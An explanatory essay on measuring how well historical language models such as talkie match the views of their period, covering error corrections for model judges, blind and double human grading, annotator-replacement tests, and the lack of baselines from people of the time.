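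Spot checks can make a reported score less accurate if researchers check only the scores that surprise them, as they are often tempted to do. Suppose that 286 of 1,000 answers are right, and that a model judge passes 90% of the right answers and fails 80% of the wrong ones. It passes 257 right answers and 143 wrong ones, so the reported score is 40%. A researcher who finds this surprisingly low checks the failures, finds 29 right answers and corrects their marks. The score rises to 43%, further from the true figure of 29%, because the researcher didn't check the passes for wrong answers.

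Another option is to have the judge grade each answer several times and send the answers with inconsistent marks to a person. Deng and colleagues tried this on students' science answers, with ten runs per answer. With two labels, 85.6% of the answers met a strict rule for agreement between runs, and the judge marked 81.1% of those correctly, compared with 77.4% under a loose rule. With five labels, only 54% met the strict rule, and the judge marked 64.1% of those correctly. Since consistent marks can still be wrong, people need to check a sample of them too.

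### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A spot check can also be used to correct the score. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The pass rate that the judge reports is a mixture of right answers it accepted and wrong answers it let through:

**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

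Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the judge in the last example, the observed rate is 0.40, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.80. The true rate is therefore (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 29%. This judge overrates models whose true rate is below 67% and underrates those above it.

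Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval, which matters because the sensitivity and specificity usually come from a small human-graded sample.

Suppose people find 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the judge marked 45 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones correctly. Its estimated sensitivity and specificity are again 0.90 and 0.80. If those figures were exact, the interval for the true rate of right answers among 1,000 would run from about 24% to 33%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also includes the uncertainty from the small sample, and runs from about 14% to 40%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity,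 because most of the answers are wrong, so the researcher would do better to use more of the checks on wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-graded answers make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That number is too low to use as a general guide. The corrected rate in their example is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

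The next table shows roughly how many human checks are needed to estimate the true rate to within 5 points, for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The figures come from the standard formulas and apply when the judge has marked a very large number of answers.

| Method | Human checks |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then apply the correction | 430 |
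| Ignore the judge and have people grade a random sample | 310 |
| Combine the human grades with the judge's marks (PPI++) | 180 |

With this judge, the correction takes more human work than doing without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right, a judge has to be correct about 85% of the time on both right and wrong answers before the correction is worth using. None of the seven judges they tested on people's votes between chatbots reached that level, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on an easier test.

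PPI++ starts with the pass rate from human grades of a random sample, then uses the judge to correct for a sample that is easier or harder than the full set. Suppose people pass 33% of the sample, while the judge passes 45% of it but only 40% of all answers. The sample was probably a little easy, so the method lowers the human figure by part of the 5-point difference, to about 30%. If the judge is poor, the method gives it little weight and relies mostly on the human grades.

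One advantage of the older correction is that it still works when the human-graded answers come from an easier or harder test than the one being scored, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. PPI++ can be biased in that situation.

### A judge that errs more on one model

All these corrections can fail if researchers measure the judge's errors on one model's answers and apply the result to another's. Suppose two models are each right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers from both. It rejects 80% of the first model's wrong answers but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more fluently. The observed scores are then 41% and 55%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on the first model gives 30% and 50%, which widens the gap from 14 points to 20 even though the models are equally accurate.

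Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
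| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human grades | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected marks put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much worse. This is because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. PPI++ picked the right model but exaggerated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value.

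The shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge graded the two models. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the corrected estimate was −8.9, with an interval entirely below zero. Similar error rates in a small sample are therefore not enough to justify using the same correction for both models.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report whether a score is raw or corrected, how many human grades the correction used, and whether those grades came from every model compared. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when sensitivity or specificity is poor. A comparison of talkie with a modern chatbot therefore needs human checks on a separate sample from each, because their prose is so different that a judge could easily make different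 mistakes on the two.

Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for these human checks because judges share many mistakes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, nine judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a study of feedback on faulty computer programs, in which a correction based on human grades for five models' feedback reduced the largest error to 1.2%. That was half the error of the best panel of judges, but the human grading took about 200 hours.

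### Blind and double grading

What the checker knows can bias a spot check. In blind grading, the checker doesn't know which model wrote an answer or what score the judge gave it. If the checker can see the judge's score, their mark may drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.8 and a historian grading blind would give it 0.5. If the historian sees the 0.8 first, they might give 0.7 instead. The apparent disagreement would then fall from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the judge is no more accurate.

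It is uncertain how strongly anchoring affects people who check model judges, but hiding the judge's score from them takes no extra work. Researchers can measure the effect by showing the score to a random half of the checkers. If the marks from that half are closer to the judge's than the marks from the other half, the difference is due to anchoring.

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) provides more evidence about knowing the source of an answer. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. About two thirds of the scenarios were moral, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. A new group of 230 people then guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They tended to prefer the models' reasons in the most personal moral dilemmas, but they agreed less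 with answers they believed came from AI.

The experiment doesn't prove that people disagreed with answers because they believed an AI wrote them. They may have guessed "AI" because they disliked an answer. To find out which happened, researchers would have to label the same answers at random as human or AI. Knowing or suspecting the source could still bias a checker, particularly when a test compares models with people.

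Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a design that others could copy in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short moral explanations, each pair with one by a student and one by GPT-4, without mentioning AI. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to identify it. They did so correctly more often than chance.

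Blinding is imperfect because style can reveal the source even when the names are hidden. A historian can often tell talkie from a modern chatbot. Removing headings and bullet points helps a little, and so does mixing in genuine passages from the period. The researcher can also ask the checkers to guess the source after they finish grading. If they guess well, the researcher should see whether their marks follow their guesses.

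Double grading, in which two people grade the same answer without consulting each other, shows how much a score depends on the grader. For *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of German legal reasoning, three people blindly graded each of 45 answers out of 100. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The pass mark was 50, so one grader could easily have passed an answer that another would have failed.

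The model judge's average mark in that study differed from the average human mark by only 0.01 points, because its errors in both directions cancelled out. For a typical answer, the judge's mark was 10.8 points away from the three human graders' average mark. Researchers who report only the difference between the overall averages can make a judge look far more accurate than it is.

If two graders disagree, they can discuss the answer and settle on a mark, but the researcher should keep the original marks as well. The settled marks always agree, so they can't be used to calculate kappa or any other measure of reliability.

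### Whose expertise counts

The right checker depends on the standard. For the period standard, it is someone who has read widely in sources from that time and place. For the hindsight standard, a present-day specialist in the subject may be better than a historian. For example, a labour economist is the right person to check an answer about whether marriage affected teachers' work. For the moral standard, the right checker depends on the norm. A lawyer, for instance, is well placed to judge whether an answer complies with the 1979 UN convention.

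The person who wrote a question is not an ideal checker of the answers. In *BenGER*, each task's writer also graded the answers to it and could see where they came from. Nagl and colleagues left these marks out when they calculated how well the human graders agreed, because the task writers knew what solution they had intended. A historian who wrote the reference answer might likewise mark down a good reply that takes a different approach.

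### Can the judge replace a human grader?

Even a good model judge will sometimes disagree with people, since people disagree with each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore check whether the judge agrees with a group of human graders about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people who have graded the same 50 to 100 answers.

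Suppose three historians and a model judge have each marked 100 answers. For each answer, we check whether the first historian's mark or the judge's is closer to the other two historians' marks. The first historian is closer on 22 answers, the judge is closer on 16, and they tie on 62, so the historian leads by 6 percentage points.

Because human grading costs more, the test then allows the judge to trail the human by a set margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for trained graders and 10 for casual online workers. The judge succeeds against this historian if the historian's lead is reliably below 20 points, which it is in this example. With only 50 answers and the same proportions, the result would narrowly miss statistical significance. We repeat the comparison with each of the other historians set aside in turn, and adjust for having run several tests. The judge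 passes if it succeeds against at least half of the historians.

Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts. A pass also applies only to the task tested. When Calderon and colleagues tried the method on images of skin lesions, all the models passed on features of colour but did poorly on shape. A judge of historical answers should likewise be tested separately on anachronism, typical reasons and style.

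In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five graders on answers written by people, so it passed. On answers written by models, it succeeded against none, and the other five judges also did worse. Models write all the answers in historical tests, so a researcher who checked a judge on students' essays could wrongly conclude that it was ready to grade talkie.

The result is tentative, however, because each grader had marked only 7 to 21 of the answers and only 15 answers were written by models. A judge can fail because the sample is too small to show that it is good enough. But this judge's correlation with the human marks was also lower for model-written answers, at 0.64 compared with 0.76, so sample size probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

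A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes the requirement that the same people grade everything, which should suit historians who can each spare only an hour or two. Each answer needs marks from at least three people, but different people can mark different answers. The procedure repeatedly draws three human marks per answer, replaces one with the judge's mark and recalculates the agreement. By default, the judge passes if disagreement reliably rises by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and has to stay below 0.44, so agreement with the judge included has to stay above 0.56.

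Omar and colleagues tried 18 judges on 20 sets of human grades, though not every judge on every set. The judges passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 answers were usually enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because that leaves too little agreement for the judge to preserve. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1.

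### When experts reasonably disagree

Some disagreements disappear once the graders have the same evidence. If one historian thinks that no town let married women teach in the 1890s and another knows about Livingston, Montana, the second can show the first the source. Other disagreements come from an unclear rubric, which the researchers can rewrite. But two well-informed historians may still disagree about whether an argument was typical of 1925 without either making a mistake.

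The usual procedure asks each person for one rating and treats the majority's choice as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this hides cases where a person considers several ratings reasonable but has to choose one. People and model judges may make that choice differently, which distorts the measured agreement between them.

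This could lead a researcher to choose the worse judge. In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers have a clear mark, and the historians would accept either a pass or a fail for the other 40. When they have to choose, they pass 28 of the 40. One judge marks all 60 clear answers correctly and fails all 40 doubtful ones, so it matches the historians on 72 answers. Another marks ten of the clear answers wrongly but passes all the doubtful ones, so it matches on 78. The second judge appears better, although it made ten real errors and the first made none.

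Letting graders tick every mark they would accept solves this problem. The first judge would then score 100 and the second 90. The ticks also show which criteria leave the most room for disagreement.

Researchers can measure the range of views better with more graders per answer. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a method for dividing a fixed budget between more answers and more graders for each one. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five graders per answer are too few for reliable results, and at least ten are needed. About 1,000 marks in total can be enough if researchers divide them well. If they only want to find the majority's view, they should use many answers with fewer graders each.

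Few projects could find ten historians of American schools, and even Chronologic had only two people compare the answers to each question. A small project will usually have to use two or three experts and report each expert's marks separately, without claiming to have measured the range of expert opinion.

A judge can pass a replacement test without representing every reasonable view. Omar and colleagues simulated graders split into a larger and a smaller group with different opinions. A judge that always sided with the larger group usually passed, while one that sided with the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If the smaller group's view is important, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three marks per answer from each.

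For moral questions, one group of graders might think a board should give scarce jobs to those who need them most, while another thinks it should ignore marriage. Averaging their marks for the answer about the married teacher would give it about half credit, which neither group would accept. Reporting one score for each norm is more informative.

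## What can be concluded when nobody from the period took the test?

Suppose a model trained on text from before 1931 answers 100 moral questions, historians check the grading carefully, and the model scores 60%. We can't conclude from this score that the model is better or worse than people of its time, because nobody put those questions to anyone in 1930. The model would be 30 points ahead if people then would have scored 30%, but 30 points behind if they would have scored 90%.

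When nobody from the period took the test, researchers don't know the contemporaneous human baseline, which is the score people living then would have earned on the same questions. For a test about the present, they can measure it, as they did with practising doctors for the Chinese medical test.

"Its time" is also vague. Talkie's answers often seem to come from around 1860 and might need a baseline other than 1930. People in 1930 would not all have earned the same score, so a researcher has to say whether the comparison is with the average adult, the average school board member or someone like Mrs Christie.

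### Why living people can't supply the baseline

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, observes that there are no living informants about social life before about 1930. Someone who was 20 in 1930 would now be about 116. Even a surviving witness would know how things turned out, and that knowledge can change how people remember their earlier opinions.

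People born later also know what followed, and they don't write as people did then, so Underwood and colleagues took almost all of Chronologic's reference answers from period texts. They have not measured how well people would do on the test, and they advise caution if anyone does, because people don't normally do this task. A historian writing as an American fashion writer of the 1870s would be imitating one, just like the model. If GPT-5.6 outscored ten historians, it would be better than them at imitation, but we still wouldn't know how it compares with the fashion writers.

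Wilkens concludes that expert judgment is desirable but not sufficient, and that researchers have to compare a model's answers with the surviving record. In that account, experts probably contribute most by choosing which sources go into the test.

### Twelve moral questions for talkie

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie 12 moral questions, on topics including the death penalty, contraception, interracial marriage and paid work by married women. They adapted eight from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey. One Gallup question, from 1936, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, which talkie completed with a verdict and a reason. They sampled at least 25 replies to each question and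 gave priority to the most common verdict.

For the eight Gallup questions, they then checked whether talkie took the same side as the public had in the oldest available poll. It did on five. If abortion is left out, because the 1962 poll asked about particular cases and the question to talkie was general, it matched on five out of seven.

Yakura and colleagues treat this as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test of whether it matches opinion in its own era. They write that no survey from the 1930s exists for these topics, which can't be quite right, since they quote the question from 1936. But all the polls date from after talkie's cutoff, and the one about sex before marriage is from 1969, almost four decades later.

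Matching five of the eight polls is weak evidence in any case, because choosing sides by coin toss would match at least five 36% of the time. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of each majority, so a poll that split 51 to 49 counts as much as one that split 95 to 5.

Even a perfect match between talkie's answers and the poll would be hard to interpret. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the date of the poll, writers may have differed from the general public, and talkie may misrepresent the writers. Any of these could cause a mismatch, and two could cancel out to produce a match. If talkie condemned something in 20 of 25 replies, it also wouldn't follow that 80% of people in 1930 condemned it, because repeated replies from a model aren't a poll.

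### Four requirements

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments in which living people talk to a historical model. These requirements are also useful for scoring such a model.

| Requirement | What researchers have to establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts the model learned from, and where they came from | Readers mistake an uneven written record for what people believed |
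| Temporal integrity | Whether the cutoff holds for the whole system, not just the original model | Later knowledge gets in through training data, prompts or safety filters |
| Interaction specification | What participants saw, and how much of it the researchers fixed in advance | The choice of questions, prompts or replies creates the contrast between past and present |
| Comparative attribution | What the comparison keeps the same | Differences in size, style or ability look like effects of the date |

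The 12 questions show why the third requirement matters. Talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of them, so a score based on them would probably exaggerate the moral difference between 1930 and today. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the set is not a neutral sample of moral topics. Wording can also mislead. Talkie at first took "For a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth, so the researchers added "deliberately". A grader who saw only the verdict would have recorded an opinion on abortion that talkie had never expressed.

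The two models didn't answer under the same conditions either. In 94 of 300 early replies, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two options. They didn't restrict talkie this way.

In the experiment, 240 adults in the United States and Britain talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict that model's verdicts. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people 100 years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

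Talking to talkie lowered people's opinion of the past, but we can't tell whether 4.66 is closer to the truth than 5.49. Earlier research found that people's ratings of their contemporaries' morals stayed fairly stable in repeated surveys, but those surveys don't go back 100 years. Participants also tended to ask talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that its answers on these subjects may have lowered the ratings for kindness and honesty in general.

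They say such an experiment can't show what people of the period believed, or that the cutoff date alone caused an effect, because talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways. They describe a historical model as a "generative extension of what was written and preserved".

### Texts and decisions from the period

A genuine passage from 1925 shows that at least one person gave a certain answer. If developers kept the passage out of the training data, the model can't have memorised it. Underwood and colleagues think it is too late to build a truly secret historical test, because the supply of old texts is finite. They suggest that developers leave specified books out of training instead.

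The scores of authentic passages in Chronologic don't supply the missing baseline, because the researchers chose the average for these themselves. The people who wrote the passages also picked their own subjects. Baman Das Basu's answer about Macaulay comes from his book on the history of education in India, and most people in India in 1922 presumably couldn't have answered in such detail.

Yakura and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison. Researchers could train a historical model further on one person's writings up to a certain date, then test it on what that person wrote afterwards. This would compare the model with a real person, but only one who left a great deal of writing.

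Diaries can reveal opinions that people kept out of print, and debates preserve the arguments on both sides, but neither can show how many people held each view. Records of decisions are better for that. In the survey of 1928, 52% of American school boards said they would not keep a woman who married while under contract, which is close to a real baseline for one question. A historian could ask talkie 100 times to act as an American school board in 1928 and decide such a case, then see whether it dismissed the teacher about half the time. The result would still concern only the boards' policy. Some members may have applied the rule without thinking it just, and the survey didn't cover teachers or parents.

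Election results have similar limits. Billings voters who rejected the women's clubs' three candidates in 1927 may have been voting on other issues as well as the marriage bar.

Researchers can also look for moral attitudes in very large collections of text. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, estimated how strongly people associated more than 20,000 concepts with morality over the past 150 years. The estimates correlated at about 0.67 with word associations people gave between 2011 and 2018. No such data exist for earlier periods, so the researchers checked whether the method found patterns they expected, such as stronger moral associations for diseases than for random words. It did, which makes the method more credible, but we still don't know how large its errors are for the 1920s.

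### Who is missing from the printed record

All these texts come from people who could write and whose words somebody preserved. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving texts overrepresent literate people with ties to institutions, and that this bias can grow when libraries choose what to keep and scan and when developers choose what to include.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of adults write nearly everything that survives, and 70% of them support the marriage bar. Only 40% of the other adults support it, so overall support is 43%. A model that reproduced the texts perfectly would still give a figure of 70%. Researchers couldn't correct this by giving the writers less weight, because they would also need the 40% figure, which nobody recorded.

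Chronologic has the same problem, even though its developers searched for overlooked perspectives. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published writing disproportionately reflects "elite experience". Testing whether a model represents people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would take a different kind of benchmark, which they expect to be very difficult to build.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) argues that historical models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, claims about public discourse and claims about whole populations. In the married teacher example, one newspaper article is enough to prove that somebody defended the marriage bar, and a broad sample of newspapers could show that the defence was common in print. Neither can show that most Americans agreed with it. Broadstreet's *History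 LLMs*, which argues for building historical models, also warns that they may reproduce the colonial and geopolitical hierarchies of the archives.

### Polls, historians and guesses about the past

A representative poll would supply the views missing from print, as long as the pollsters reached the people whom publishers ignored. Gallup's polls began in 1935, after talkie's cutoff. But researchers could train a model with a cutoff of 1940 and compare its answers with polls from the late 1930s, after removing reports of the results from its training text. This would test whether a model trained on print can match public opinion. Polls usually record people's choices without their reasons, so they can provide a baseline for verdicts but not for a rubric that scores a whole paragraph.

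Historians could estimate how people in 1925 would have answered. Their knowledge of the sources should help, but nobody can check an estimate for 1925 directly. To test their accuracy, the same historians could estimate the results of polls from the late 1930s that they haven't seen. If they are usually wrong by 20 percentage points, their figures for 1925 need a margin of error at least that wide.

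There is good reason to test people in this way, because they often misjudge how opinion has changed. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, studied how well Americans judge past opinion. Mastroianni describes the results in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. Each of the 943 people in a representative sample saw 20 of 51 poll questions and estimated how the public had answered them in the earliest and latest years available. The average estimate of the change was wrong on nearly every question. It was too large on 57% and in the wrong direction on another 20%. Older people did no better than younger ones, so having lived through a period didn't seem to help.

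People's main error was underestimating how liberal the past already was. If a moral test counts liberal answers as right, present-day guesses would set the baseline too low and make a historical model look more liberal than its period.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reply that this standard is too strict. They reanalysed that study and two others, and found a correlation of about 0.7 between the changes people perceived and the changes in the polls. When individuals thought that opinion had changed, they got the direction right 70% of the time. That is a fair defence of the public, but a baseline needs the percentage who held a view at the time, and the direction of change doesn't provide it. Suppose 45% of people in some past year gave the answer that a rubric counts as right, and 70% do today. Participants who guess 25% for the past and 70% for today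 have the direction right. But measured against their guess of 25%, a model that scored 40% would appear 15 points ahead of its time when it was really 5 points behind.

Such guesses are also easy to influence. The people who talked to talkie lowered their rating of the past by 0.83 points in a session that typically lasted 22 minutes. Researchers who want an independent estimate from living people should therefore collect it before showing them any of the model's answers.

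### A modern model as the comparison

Giving a modern model the same questions is easy, but it compares one model with another rather than with people. The modern model's answers aren't a reliable baseline even for people today, because developers deliberately reshape a model's answers after its initial training, particularly on taboo subjects and moral conflict (Neuman and Coleman, 2026, *The Third Ambition*). GPT-5.5's reluctance to take sides may be an example.

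A modern model is more useful for comparison when it closely resembles the historical one. Talkie's developers also trained a model of the same design on modern web text. If both answered the same questions and talkie defended the marriage bar more often, the training text would be the most likely reason. Yakura and colleagues recommend this comparison for future experiments.

A modern model could also play a sample of people from 1930, though its answers may be inaccurate. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) used detailed life stories to make a model answer as particular people would. This worked for people living between 2015 and 2021, but the researchers would not expect similar accuracy for 1950. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens cite another study in which simulated survey answers underrepresented minority opinions, so Mrs Christie's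 view might be almost absent from the sample.

A modern model can also misread genuine old documents. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), six models estimated temperatures from descriptions of the weather in German texts spanning several centuries. The best of them followed the ups and downs of the climate record well, but all six made the past too warm, by amounts that depended on the era. Removing clues to the date didn't eliminate the bias. The correlation with the real climate didn't reveal it either, just as people can be right about the direction of moral change but wrong about the starting point. The researchers suggest that the bias may arise partly because words such as "severe" changed meaning over the centuries. A model that reads letters from 1925 to estimate how many people approved of something could make a similar mistake.

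### Predictions that people did make at the time

For some questions, there are dated answers from people of the period. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, used GPT-5.1 to grade comments from December 2015 on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. He collected the 30 front-page discussions from each day of that month, 930 in all. For each discussion, the model looked up what had happened since and gave individual commenters grades such as A+ or F. The grading took about an hour and cost about $58. On the project's *Hall of Fame* page, the top commenter has 25 grades and an average of 3.83, or A−.

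The Hacker News commenters couldn't have known what would happen, and their dated comments are still available. A researcher could therefore show the same articles to a model with a cutoff of November 2015, mix its comments with the human ones, hide who wrote each comment and have one judge grade them all. If the model did better, "better than its time" would have a clear but narrow meaning, which is that the model predicted better than the people who commented on Hacker News that month. Karpathy graded only people and didn't make this comparison.

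The grading would also need to be stricter. Karpathy spent a few hours browsing the results but reports no systematic check by people. GPT-5.1 decided whom to grade, and the prompt included sample grades next to usernames, which may have influenced the model. It also seems to have rewarded qualities other than accurate prediction. One A+ on the *Hall of Fame* page went to a comment that was "clear-eyed about Go's runtime complexity", which is praise for describing a programming language well. Hindsight bias may have affected the grades too.

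Historians could try something similar with talkie. Newspapers and magazines from 1931 must contain many predictions about the years ahead, which shouldn't be in talkie's training data. A historian could ask talkie the questions those predictions answer and grade both sets of answers blind. Letters to the editor about married teachers would allow a similar comparison on a moral question, if the graders agreed on a norm beforehand. Both baselines would represent only people who got into print.

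| Claim | Comparison it requires | Does the comparison exist? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model met 60% of the criteria" | None, apart from checks on the grading | Not needed |
| "Somebody in 1930 could have given this answer" | Texts from that time and place | Often |
| "This view was common in print" | A count across a broad, documented sample of period texts | Possible for many topics |
| "The old training text caused the difference from a modern model" | A model of the same design trained on modern text | Yes, for talkie |
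| "Most people in 1930 held this view" | A representative poll from about 1930 | Not for the 12 questions put to talkie |
| "The model predicts better than people of its time" | Dated human predictions on the same questions, graded blind by the same rubric | The raw material exists for 2015 and probably for 1931 |
| "The model is morally better than its time" | Answers by a representative sample of people from the period to the same questions, graded by the same named norm | No |
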